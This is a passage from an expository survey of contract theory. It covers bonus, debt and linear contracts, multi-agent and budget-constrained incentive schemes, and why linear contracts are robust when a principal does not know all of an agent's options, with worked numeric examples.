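The payments are odd even though the example's probabilities satisfy the *monotone likelihood ratio property*, which means that for any two actions, a higher reward is always stronger evidence of the costlier one. With two actions, this property ensures that paying only for the highest reward is optimal. With more than two, it does so if surplus also rises with each costlier action. The example violates this condition only at the last step, where surplus falls from about 2.99 to 2.89.

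The proof for the case of rising surplus starts from any optimal contract and shifts payments from lower rewards to the highest one, keeping the agent's expected pay for his current action the same. By the likelihood ratio property, this makes lower-cost actions less attractive to him and higher-cost ones more attractive. If he eventually switches to a higher-cost action, the principal gains, because that action produces more surplus and the agent is no better off than before.

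### Bonuses and debt

A contract that pays only for the highest reward is a *bonus contract*. It is cheap for the principal on average but can require a large payment when the reward comes. Suppose the outcomes are again worth 0, 0.5 and 1, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 if the agent idles and 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 if he works. Working now costs him 0.17. Each of these contracts is just enough to make him work:

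| Contract | Pay after 0 | Pay after 0.5 | Pay after 1 | Average pay | Principal keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus for the top outcome | 0 | 0 | 0.567 | 0.227 | 0.373 |
| Debt | 0 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Linear | 0 | 0.243 | 0.486 | 0.291 | 0.309 |
| Prize for 0.5 or more | 0 | 0.425 | 0.425 | 0.34 | 0.26 |

The top outcome is four times as likely if the agent works, but the middling one is only a third more likely. The more a contract pays for the middling outcome, therefore, the more it costs the principal to get him to work.

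The principal might still choose the prize in the last row if company rules forbid paying more than 0.425. *Midterm Review* (2026) studies such a cap when output can take any value and higher output is always stronger evidence of effort. The best contract pays the full cap if output reaches a threshold and nothing otherwise, much like a promotion. Among contracts with the same expected cost when the agent works, this one pays an idle agent the least on average. If the cap is lower, the principal has to lower the threshold to keep the agent working, so she rewards weaker evidence of effort.

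The bonus in the first row has a different weakness. The principal keeps 0.5 after a middling result but only 0.433 after a top one. An agent with a middling result could secretly add 0.5 of his own money, report a reward of 1, and collect 0.567. The principal would also prefer a middling result to a top one. To prevent both problems, economists often require that the amount the principal keeps never fall as the reward rises.

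Innes showed in 1990 that, with a risk-neutral agent, limited liability and the monotone likelihood ratio property, the best contract that satisfies this condition is a *debt contract*. The agent owes the principal a fixed sum out of what the project earns and keeps the rest, like an entrepreneur who has borrowed from a bank. In the table, the principal takes everything the project earns up to the debt of 0.45, and the agent keeps every unit above it, so he gains nothing by adding his own money. A debt contract is as close to a bonus as the condition allows, because it shifts as much of the agent's pay as possible to the highest rewards.

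*Simple versus Optimal Contracts* mentions debt contracts as the only common alternative to linear ones that its authors know of in the economics literature. In the table, the debt contract costs the principal 0.013 more than the bonus does, and the linear contract costs her 0.065 more than the bonus.

### How much can a linear contract lose?

*Simple versus Optimal Contracts* also bounds how much worse the best linear contract can be than the optimal one. If the agent has n actions, counting the free one, the optimal contract earns the principal at most n times as much as the best linear contract.

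In the proof, the agent's share rises from 0 to 1. Each time he switches actions, he moves to one with a higher average reward and surplus. He is indifferent between the two actions at the share where he switches, so the principal receives the whole increase in surplus, and her profit at that share is at least as large as the increase. At a share of 1 he chooses the action with the highest surplus. This surplus is therefore the sum of at most n increases, counting the surplus he produces at a share of 0 as the first. Each increase is at most her best linear profit, and no contract can earn her more than the highest surplus.

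In the example with rewards of 0, 1 and 7, the surplus rises by 3, from 0 to 3, and then by 1, to 4. Neither increase exceeds the best linear profit, which is 3.

The bound is tight. Suppose the agent has four actions, each of which leads to its own reward with certainty:

| Reward | Cost | Surplus | Smallest share that induces it | Principal keeps under that share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
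| 10 | 8.1 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 100 | 97.2 | 2.8 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 996.3 | 3.7 | 0.999 | 1 |

No linear contract earns the principal more than 1. But the reward reveals the action, so she can pay 996.3 for a reward of 1,000 and nothing otherwise, which leaves her 3.7. Each reward here is ten times the previous one, and as that factor grows, the ratio of her profit to that of the best linear contract approaches 4.

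The table also shows that a large loss requires rewards and costs to grow enormously while the surplus barely changes. If the highest average reward is at most H times the lowest, the worst loss factor grows only as the logarithm of H, and the same is true if H instead bounds the ratio between the highest and lowest costs. *Simple versus Optimal Contracts* calls the bad cases pathological because they need many actions and a wide range of both rewards and costs.

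That is reassuring about losses of a factor of ten, but less so about smaller ones. With two actions, the principal can earn almost twice as much from the optimal contract as from the best linear one. In the opening example, the principal loses a fifth of the possible profit by using the linear contract.

Even with only three possible outcomes, the loss from using a linear contract has no upper limit. To show this, *Simple versus Optimal Contracts* changes the example so that each action leads to either 0 or 1,000, with the same average reward as before. The most expensive action also has a tiny chance, say 1%, of producing 1,001. The principal can then pay 99,630 for a reward of 1,001 and nothing otherwise. The agent's expected pay just covers his cost of 996.3, and the principal keeps about 3.7 on average, compared with about 1.01 from the best linear contract. With more actions, the ratio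 between these two profits can grow without limit. But this contract requires her to pay almost a hundred times what the project brings in, so a principal with limited funds could not offer it.

Other monotone contracts, including debt and bonuses for the top outcome, have the same problem as linear ones. *Simple versus Optimal Contracts* proves that even the best monotone contract can earn n − 1 times less than the optimal contract. In the example it uses, the principal needs to pay a large sum for the second-highest reward and nothing for the highest.

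### Seeing each agent's own result

When a principal hires a team, she may see how each member's part of the job turned out. *Multi-Agent Contract Design* (Castiglioni, Marchesi and Gatti, 2023) studies a model in which each agent's result, such as the number of products a salesman sells, depends only on his own action and on luck. The principal's reward can depend on all the results together, but she loses nothing by paying each agent for his own result alone, because his colleagues' results contain no information about his action.

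Take the two projects with two tasks, where a task succeeds with probability 0.8 if its agent works, at a cost of 0.03, and 0.2 if he idles. If the principal sees each task, she can pay an agent 0.03/0.6 = 0.05 when his own task succeeds and nothing when it fails. He then expects 0.04 if he works. Her profit from hiring both agents changes as follows:

| Project needs | She sees only the project | She sees each task |
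|---|---|---|
| both tasks | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| either task | 0.48 | 0.88 |

When either task is enough for the project to succeed, the project's success is weak evidence of one agent's effort, since its probability is 0.96 if he works and 0.84 if he idles. Paying him for success in his own task is much cheaper, and the principal now hires both agents instead of one. When the project needs both tasks, she gains nothing from seeing each task's result, because it is only as good evidence of effort as the project's success. An agent's effort makes both his own task and the project four times as likely to succeed, with the project's probability rising from 0.16 to 0.64.

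Even then, the principal benefits from seeing each task if she worries about bad equilibria. An agent with a 0.0625 share in the whole project idles if he expects the other to idle, but an agent who gets 0.05 for his own task is willing to work whatever he expects the other to do. Castiglioni and colleagues point out that agents in their model don't affect one another's pay, so the principal doesn't have to worry about which equilibrium they will play.

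The subtraction argument applies to each task separately, so the principal again pays nothing for failure. But the contract is a *piece rate*, a fixed sum for each agent's own success, rather than a share of the principal's reward. The two differ whenever the value of one agent's success depends on whether the others succeed.

The principal still has to decide which actions to induce. Linear programs give the smallest payment that induces each action of each agent, but the number of combinations of actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. Castiglioni and colleagues find an efficient algorithm for rewards with increasing returns, provided that an agent's more costly actions make good results more likely. Without that condition, it is NP-hard to guarantee any fixed fraction of the best profit. For diminishing returns, their algorithm guarantees a profit of about 63% of the best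 contract's reward, minus that contract's full payments and a small error. This can be far less than 63% of the best profit. If the best contract brings in 1 and pays out 0.5, its profit is 0.5, but the guarantee is about 0.13.

Individual piece rates can also look unfair. Brüstle and colleagues describe two agents who each succeed half the time if they work and never if they idle. Working has a cost of 0.1 for one and 0.01 for the other, so the principal pays the first 0.2 per success and the second 0.02. If she must pay successful agents equally, a fixed sum per success has only one equilibrium. A sum that varies with the number of successes can have several, and her profit in the best one can be arbitrarily many times her profit in the worst.

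Colleagues' results become useful to the principal when the same luck affects everyone. Suppose two salesmen face a market that is good or bad with equal probability. In a good market, a salesman who works always succeeds and an idle one succeeds half the time. In a bad market, a salesman who works succeeds half the time and an idle one never does. Working costs 0.1. If a salesman is paid only for his own success, he must receive 0.2 per success to be willing to work, so his expected pay is 0.15.

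The principal can do better by paying the salesman 0.8 only if he succeeds and his colleague, who is also working, fails. The colleague's failure shows that the market is bad, and in a bad market an idle salesman never succeeds. A working salesman succeeds while his colleague fails an eighth of the time, so his expected pay is 0.1, exactly his cost. But the scheme gives him a reason to sabotage his colleague.

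### Dividing a fixed budget

Goel and Hann-Caruthers also let the principal see each agent's own success or failure, but they give her a budget that she can use only for rewards, so unspent money is worth nothing to her. Each agent chooses his own probability of success, at a cost that rises faster and faster as that probability increases. The budget is too small to make any agent certain to succeed.

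As before, paying for failure never helps, but piece rates are no longer optimal. Goel and Hann-Caruthers prove that if the principal values every agent's success, an optimal contract always divides the entire budget among the agents who succeed, whatever her exact goal. Each agent's pay therefore depends on his colleagues' results, because the principal can promise him the money freed when a colleague fails. This is so even though those results carry no information about his effort.

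For example, suppose the budget is 1 and two agents succeed with probabilities p₁ and p₂, at costs of p₁² and 2p₂². The principal wants as many successes as possible.

| Rule | Agent 1 succeeds | Agent 2 succeeds | Average successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for each success | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| 0.5 each, but only if both succeed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| whole budget to a lone success, equal split if both succeed | 0.452 | 0.194 | 0.645 |

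The second rule fails because each agent's effort is worth little when his colleague is likely to fail, so both give up. Under the third rule, an agent who succeeds alone earns the whole budget.

The proof is harder than this example suggests, because the agents compete. Promising one agent more can lead another to try less, so the principal cannot give leftover money to just any agent. Goel and Hann-Caruthers show that there is always a way to distribute it that raises every agent's effort.

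Many contracts spend the whole budget on successful agents, and with a large team they are hard to write down. Goel and Hann-Caruthers prove that the principal needs only a simple kind, which they call *Luce contracts* after the psychologist Duncan Luce's theory of choice. She gives each agent a weight and can also rank the agents into priority classes. The budget goes to the highest class with a successful agent, and the successful agents in that class divide it in proportion to their weights. If there are two of them, with weights 2 and 1, they receive two thirds and one third.

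With two agents and quadratic costs like these, the equal split is optimal whenever the principal values their successes equally, even if one agent's effort is much more costly. Whether this holds for larger teams or other cost functions is an open question.

Luce contracts can also be useful to a principal who can keep what she does not spend. To get the same efforts from piece rates as from the equal split, she would have to promise about 0.90 for agent 1's success and 0.77 for agent 2's. She pays 0.558 in total on average either way, but the piece rates cost her 1.68 when both agents succeed, while the Luce contract never costs her more than 1.

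## When are linear contracts best even with many outcomes?

In the three-outcome example, a bonus of 0.25 for the top reward did better than any linear contract because the principal knew that an idle agent never reaches it. Suppose instead that she doesn't know how often each reward occurs. The rewards are still 0, 0.5 and 1, and she knows that the agent brings in 0.4 on average if he idles and 0.6 if he works, and that working costs him 0.1.

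In this position, the principal can choose a contract by comparing *guarantees*. A contract's guarantee is the lowest expected profit it could bring in any situation consistent with what she knows. She doesn't need to assign probabilities to these situations, unlike a principal who knows how agents' private costs are distributed.

The bonus has a poor guarantee. For all she knows, the project brings in either 0 or 1 and never 0.5. The agent then reaches 1 with probability 0.4 if he idles and 0.6 if he works. Working adds only 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05 to his expected pay, so he idles and collects 0.1 on average, which leaves her 0.3. The best linear contract pays him nothing and leaves her 0.4 on average, however the rewards are distributed.

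### When the principal knows only averages

Dütting and colleagues prove a result for any team whose members each either work or idle (*Multi-Agent Contracts*, Proposition B.1). Suppose the principal knows the agents' costs and the average reward f(S) when each group S works, but not how the rewards are distributed. Then some linear contract guarantees the principal at least as much as any other contract, provided that the lowest possible reward is 0 and extra effort never lowers the average reward.

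The proof reduces the problem to the binary case. Only average rewards matter under a linear contract, so the guarantee of the best linear contract, α*, equals its profit.

Now take any other contract t, and let R be the highest possible reward. One distribution consistent with the averages is all-or-nothing: group S brings in R with probability f(S)/R and 0 otherwise. The project then has only two outcomes, so by Proposition 2.1 t cannot earn more than α*. This gives

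guarantee of α* = profit of α* if rewards are all-or-nothing ≥ profit of t if rewards are all-or-nothing ≥ guarantee of t.

The last step holds because the all-or-nothing case is one of those that t's guarantee has to cover.

The argument for a linear contract holds only if the principal can't rule out that case. A shop owner who knows average monthly sales usually also knows that sales don't alternate between zero and a record. The guarantee can also be expensive. In the example, it costs the principal 0.1 if the original probabilities are correct.

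The all-or-nothing argument also needs a single measure of output. With two tasks that each succeed or fail, the same averages can arise whether the tasks always succeed together or succeed independently. Zuo (2026) proves in *Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts* that a linear contract still has the best guarantee for a single agent, where "linear" now means that the contract pays a fixed rate for each task's result, and the rates can differ between tasks.

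For example, suppose an agent chooses success probabilities a₁ and a₂ for two tasks, at a cost of a₁² + a₂², and the principal pays him 1 if both succeed. Zuo's method, called *concavification*, first finds the agent's highest possible expected pay for each choice, under the distribution of results that suits him best. Here the tasks would succeed together as often as possible, so his expected pay would be the smaller of a₁ and a₂. He would then choose 0.25 for each task, for an expected pay of 0.25 and a cost of 0.125.

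A contract that pays 0.5 for each successful task leads the agent to the same choice as the joint bonus, for the same average pay, and never pays less than the joint bonus, whatever the results. Zuo proves that such a linear contract exists for any starting contract, after allowing for a fixed payment that the principal can then drop. The linear contract's profit does not depend on how the results are distributed, so its guarantee is at least as good as the starting contract's. By contrast, if the tasks succeed independently, the joint bonus pays a₁a₂ on average, which is less than the cost of any effort, so the agent does nothing.

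### When the agent may have unknown options

In *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, Carroll (2015) studies a principal who knows some of the agent's possible actions, with their costs and the chances of each reward. The agent may also have actions that she doesn't know about, which could have any cost and any distribution of rewards.

Walton and Carroll (2022), in *A General Framework for Robust Contracting Models*, use an example to explain the appeal of a linear contract. An agent receives a quarter of what he produces, and the principal knows one action that would leave him at least 1,500 after costs. He will choose a different action only if it is at least as good for him, so his pay must average at least 1,500. The principal receives three times as much as he does, so she gets at least 4,500 on average.

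A prize does not give the principal this assurance. Suppose she pays 2,000 for any output of at least 2,500, and the agent's known action reaches that level for certain at a cost of 500. He is again sure of a net 1,500. But he may also be able to produce exactly 2,500 without effort. He would then do that, and she would keep only 500.

Kambhampati, Toikka and Vohra (2024), in *Randomization and the Robustness of Linear Contracts*, give a formula for the guarantee of a linear contract. Let U(α) be the most the agent can gain from his known actions when his share is α. If this is positive, the guarantee is

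(1 − α) · U(α)/α.

The agent's expected pay must be at least U(α), so the average reward must be at least U(α)/α, and the principal keeps a fraction 1 − α of it. In the worst case, the agent takes an action that requires no effort and yields an average reward of exactly U(α)/α.

In the familiar example, working costs the agent 0.25 and leads to success half the time, while idling never does, so U(α) = 0.5α − 0.25.

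| Agent's share | Profit if he has no other actions | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.033 |
| 0.71 | 0.145 | 0.043 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.038 |

At a share of 0.5, the agent gains nothing from working, so he might switch to any free action, even one that produces almost nothing. A principal who worries about such actions should pay him more than the minimum, and a share of about 0.71 gives her the best guarantee. If she is unsure only about the distribution of rewards, she has no reason to raise the share.

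Kambhampati and colleagues also give a short proof of Carroll's result that no contract has a better guarantee than the best linear one. Let w(y) be the payment for a reward of y, and U the most the agent can gain from his known actions under this contract. Finding the worst new action is a linear program: minimize the principal's profit, subject to the agent gaining at least U. By the duality theorem of linear programming, there are numbers λ ≥ 0 and μ for which the guarantee equals λU + μ and

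y − w(y) ≥ λ w(y) + μ for every reward y.

The left side of the inequality is the principal's profit, so if the agent's expected pay is at least U, her expected profit is at least λU + μ.

Suppose the principal raises each payment until the two sides of the inequality are equal. The new contract pays (y − μ)/(1 + λ), which is a straight line in y. No payment has fallen, so the agent's known actions are worth at least as much to him as before, and the guarantee is no lower. Setting y = 0 in the inequality shows that μ cannot be positive, so the contract pays a share 1/(1 + λ) of y plus a fixed payment that is not negative. By the subtraction argument, the principal can drop the fixed payment.

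### Which features of the model matter

Walton and Carroll ask which features of the single-agent model this argument needs. They describe whoever signs the contract, whether a worker or a whole firm, only by the distributions of rewards that might result from each contract. Two conditions are enough for a linear contract to have the best guarantee:

- *Richness*: if some distribution might result, so might any other with the same average reward that pays the signer at least as much.
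- *Responsiveness*: suppose a new contract pays at least as much as the old one for every distribution that might have resulted, and no more for some distribution that could not have. Then that distribution still cannot result.

Suppose a contract of any form pays the signer 30% of the average reward in the worst case. Richness implies that no other possible response gives the signer a larger fraction. If the principal switches to a 30% share, every response that was possible before pays the signer at least as much as it did. Responses with a lower average reward than the worst case were impossible under the old contract, and Responsiveness implies that they remain impossible under the new one. The principal therefore keeps 70% of an average reward at least as high as in the old worst case.

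Responsiveness can fail when the signer is also uncertain. Walton and Carroll consider a principal who pays a supervisor, who in turn pays an agent. A linear contract is best for the principal if the supervisor knows everything the agent can do, or if she may know more than the principal and guards against whatever she does not know. But if the supervisor knows only what the principal knows and also maximizes her own guarantee, a nonlinear contract can be better. Walton and Carroll also prove a partial converse. Setting aside contracts that can never be optimal, if a slightly stronger form of Richness holds and Responsiveness fails, then a nonlinear contract is strictly better than every linear one for some way of valuing the outcomes.

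Limited liability matters here as well. If the principal could demand payments from the signer, she would do best to sell the project.

### Teams that might be playing any game

*Robust Incentives for Teams* (Dai and Toikka, 2022) extends Carroll's approach to several agents. The principal knows some of the actions each agent can take, but any agent may have others, and she doesn't know how these would affect the project. A linear contract again gives her the best guarantee. Fixed shares are also best for partners who must divide everything they produce among themselves.

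This is so even if she can see each agent's own output. In Dai and Toikka (2017), an earlier version of the paper, a tournament shows why she might ignore that information. Two agents compete for a prize that goes to whoever produces more and is split if they tie. Suppose each has an action that takes no effort, that the principal doesn't know about, and that makes him the winner as long as the other sticks to known actions, perhaps by taking credit for the other's work. If both take this action, nothing gets produced. Whatever the other does, each agent does at least as well by taking it, and the only equilibrium is for both to take it. The principal then pays the prize and receives nothing.

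Dai and Toikka show that a similar problem arises whenever a contract lets two agents rank results differently. Such a contract guarantees the principal no more than she would get by offering nothing. To avoid this, she must make all the agents' payments rise and fall together, in fixed proportions. A version of Carroll's argument then shows that their total pay should also be proportional to her reward.

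Even the best linear contract may guarantee nothing, because workers can free-ride. The potential of a combination of actions is the expected reward minus each worker's cost divided by his share. The combination with the highest potential is always an equilibrium. Unknown actions can only raise the highest potential, so the expected reward in that equilibrium is at least the highest potential among the known combinations.

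Suppose the two agents have costs of 0.06 each and succeed together with probability 0.8. If they are partners who each get half the reward, the potential when both work is 0.8 − 0.12 − 0.12 = 0.56. Whatever other actions they have, there is an equilibrium with a surplus of at least 0.56, compared with 0.68 if they have no other actions. If instead a principal gives each of them 27% of the reward, she is assured of at least 0.46 × (0.8 − 0.12/0.27), or about 0.16, by the same reasoning. She could keep 0.52 if she knew all their options.

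The partners' best shares are proportional to the square roots of their costs. If idling is free, they can guarantee a positive surplus only if some known combination of actions has an average reward greater than

(√c₁ + … + √cₙ)².

With one agent, this requires only that the reward exceed the cost, but with more agents it requires much more. Suppose four partners have costs of 0.1 each, and their project succeeds with probability 0.9 if all of them work and never otherwise. Their surplus would be 0.5 if they all worked, and if they have no other actions, this is an equilibrium with equal shares. But the formula gives 1.6, so no division of the reward guarantees them anything.

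Zuo gives a different reason to avoid nonlinear pay in teams when the agents know only average rewards. If the project needs every agent's effort and at least one agent's contract is not affine, zero effort by everyone is the only equilibrium that holds under every possible reward distribution. This argument for linear pay is weaker than it may appear, because real agents might well work based on a reasonable guess about the distribution, even though their efforts would not be an equilibrium under every other one.

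### Drawing the share at random

So far the principal has offered one fixed contract. In Carroll's model, she can get a strictly higher guarantee by choosing at random among several linear contracts whenever the best fixed contract gives the agent a positive share. Kambhampati (2022) proves this in *Randomization is Optimal in the Robust Principal-Agent Problem*.

The agent in the earlier example succeeds half the time at a cost of 0.25. A share of 0.8 guarantees the principal 0.0375, and a share of 0.4 guarantees nothing, because the agent won't work for it. But if she offers 0.4 a quarter of the time and 0.8 otherwise, her guarantee is about 0.056, higher than the 0.043 from the best fixed share.

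The mixture works because no single unknown action is the worst case for both shares. Against a share of 0.8, the worst case is a free action that brings in 0.1875 on average. But an agent with a share of 0.4 would also take that action, and the principal would keep 60% of what it brings in. An action that costs the agent 0.15 would leave an agent with the 0.4 share idle, but it must bring in 0.375 on average before an agent with the 0.8 share prefers it to the known action. In either case, the principal keeps about 0.056 on average.

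Unlike the lotteries over payments described earlier, this works with a single agent, because he sees his share before he chooses his action.

*Randomization and the Robustness of Linear Contracts* (Kambhampati, Peng and colleagues, 2025) finds the best mixture, which draws the share from a continuous range. In this example, that range is 0 to about 0.81, and the guarantee rises to about 0.093, more than twice that of the best fixed share. The proportional gain can be arbitrarily large. If the known action brings in 1 at a cost of 0.9, mixing raises the guarantee almost eightfold, from about 0.0026 to 0.020.

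Kambhampati and colleagues prove that a principal who randomizes over contracts can replace each one with a suitable linear contract without lowering her guarantee. Letting the agent choose from a menu does not help her.

Drawing the agent's share at random can protect the principal if his options are fixed before the draw, for example by which worker takes the job. But if he can look for a shortcut after seeing his share, she faces the worst case for whichever share she draws, so randomizing gains her nothing.

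### Agents who cannot affect one another

The traps for teams also depend on agents being able to interfere with one another's work. *Robust Performance Evaluation of Independent and Identical Agents* (Kambhampati, 2024) studies a principal who can rule this out. She knows that the agents have separate tasks, independent results and the same options, but she doesn't know all of those options. She must also offer every agent the same contract.

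In the simplest case, each of two agents has a known action that succeeds for certain at a cost of 0.25, and one unknown action that is less likely to succeed. Each success is worth 1. If the principal pays each agent 0.5 for his own success, the agent gains 0.25 from the known action, so he will switch to a free action only if it succeeds at least half the time. In the worst case, the unknown action is free and succeeds just over half the time, and both agents switch. The principal then keeps about 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 per agent.

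Now suppose she pays each agent 0.5 only if both succeed. An agent whose colleague takes the known action, which always succeeds, faces the same choice as before, so the worst case is still a free action that succeeds just over half the time. But when both agents switch to that action, each is paid for only about half of his successes, and the principal keeps about 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375 per agent. If both take the known action, the two contracts cost her the same. The joint bonus costs her less only when the agents do worse than she hoped, and her guarantee is determined by that case.

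Joint pay has a weakness when there are many unknown actions, because each agent may repeatedly cut his effort in response to the other's cuts. Kambhampati proves that joint pay is still best for two agents who each succeed or fail. The optimal contract pays an agent more for success when his colleague also succeeds, and it is not linear in their results. For larger teams and more levels of output, the best contract is still not linear, and each agent's pay must depend on someone else's result.

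In the published version, *Robust performance evaluation of independent agents*, Kambhampati (2024) calls this an *anti-informativeness principle*. Under the informativeness principle, the principal should ignore the result of a colleague who works independently when paying an agent. But if she doesn't know what the agents can do, she can learn from that result whether they have found an easier option.

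### How persuasive is the worst case?

The criterion can seem too pessimistic. In the example with one agent, raising the agent's share from 0.5 to 0.71 lowers the principal's profit by about 0.1, from 0.25, if the agent has no hidden actions. She gives up that profit to protect herself against a free shortcut that may not exist.

In *When are Robust Contracts Linear?*, an earlier draft of their paper, Walton and Carroll (2019) reply that the shortcut need not be free, since the same reasoning applies if the principal can put a lower limit on what it costs to produce a given average reward. They treat maximizing the guarantee as a way to state precisely what is robust about linear contracts, not as a description of what principals really do. Many contracts may be somewhat robust, but one that maximizes the guarantee is special. They concede that this defense does not cover their cautious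 supervisors, because the principal has to predict what those supervisors will actually do.

Dai and Toikka suggest a more practical reading, in which one contract has to serve many teams. For example, a large airline's cabin crews change members often and face different aircraft, passengers and delays. Each crew knows the situation on board, but a contract can't list every case. It makes sense for the airline to want a contract that works tolerably for every crew, though with hundreds of crews it would presumably care about their average performance as well as the worst case.

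Kambhampati's objection seems more serious, that the principal may be guarding against too many situations. A manager can want a robust contract and still know that her salesmen have no way to sabotage each other. If she uses that knowledge, a joint bonus gives her the best guarantee. The case for linear contracts therefore depends less on general caution than on whether she has good reason to fear the situations in which other contracts fail.
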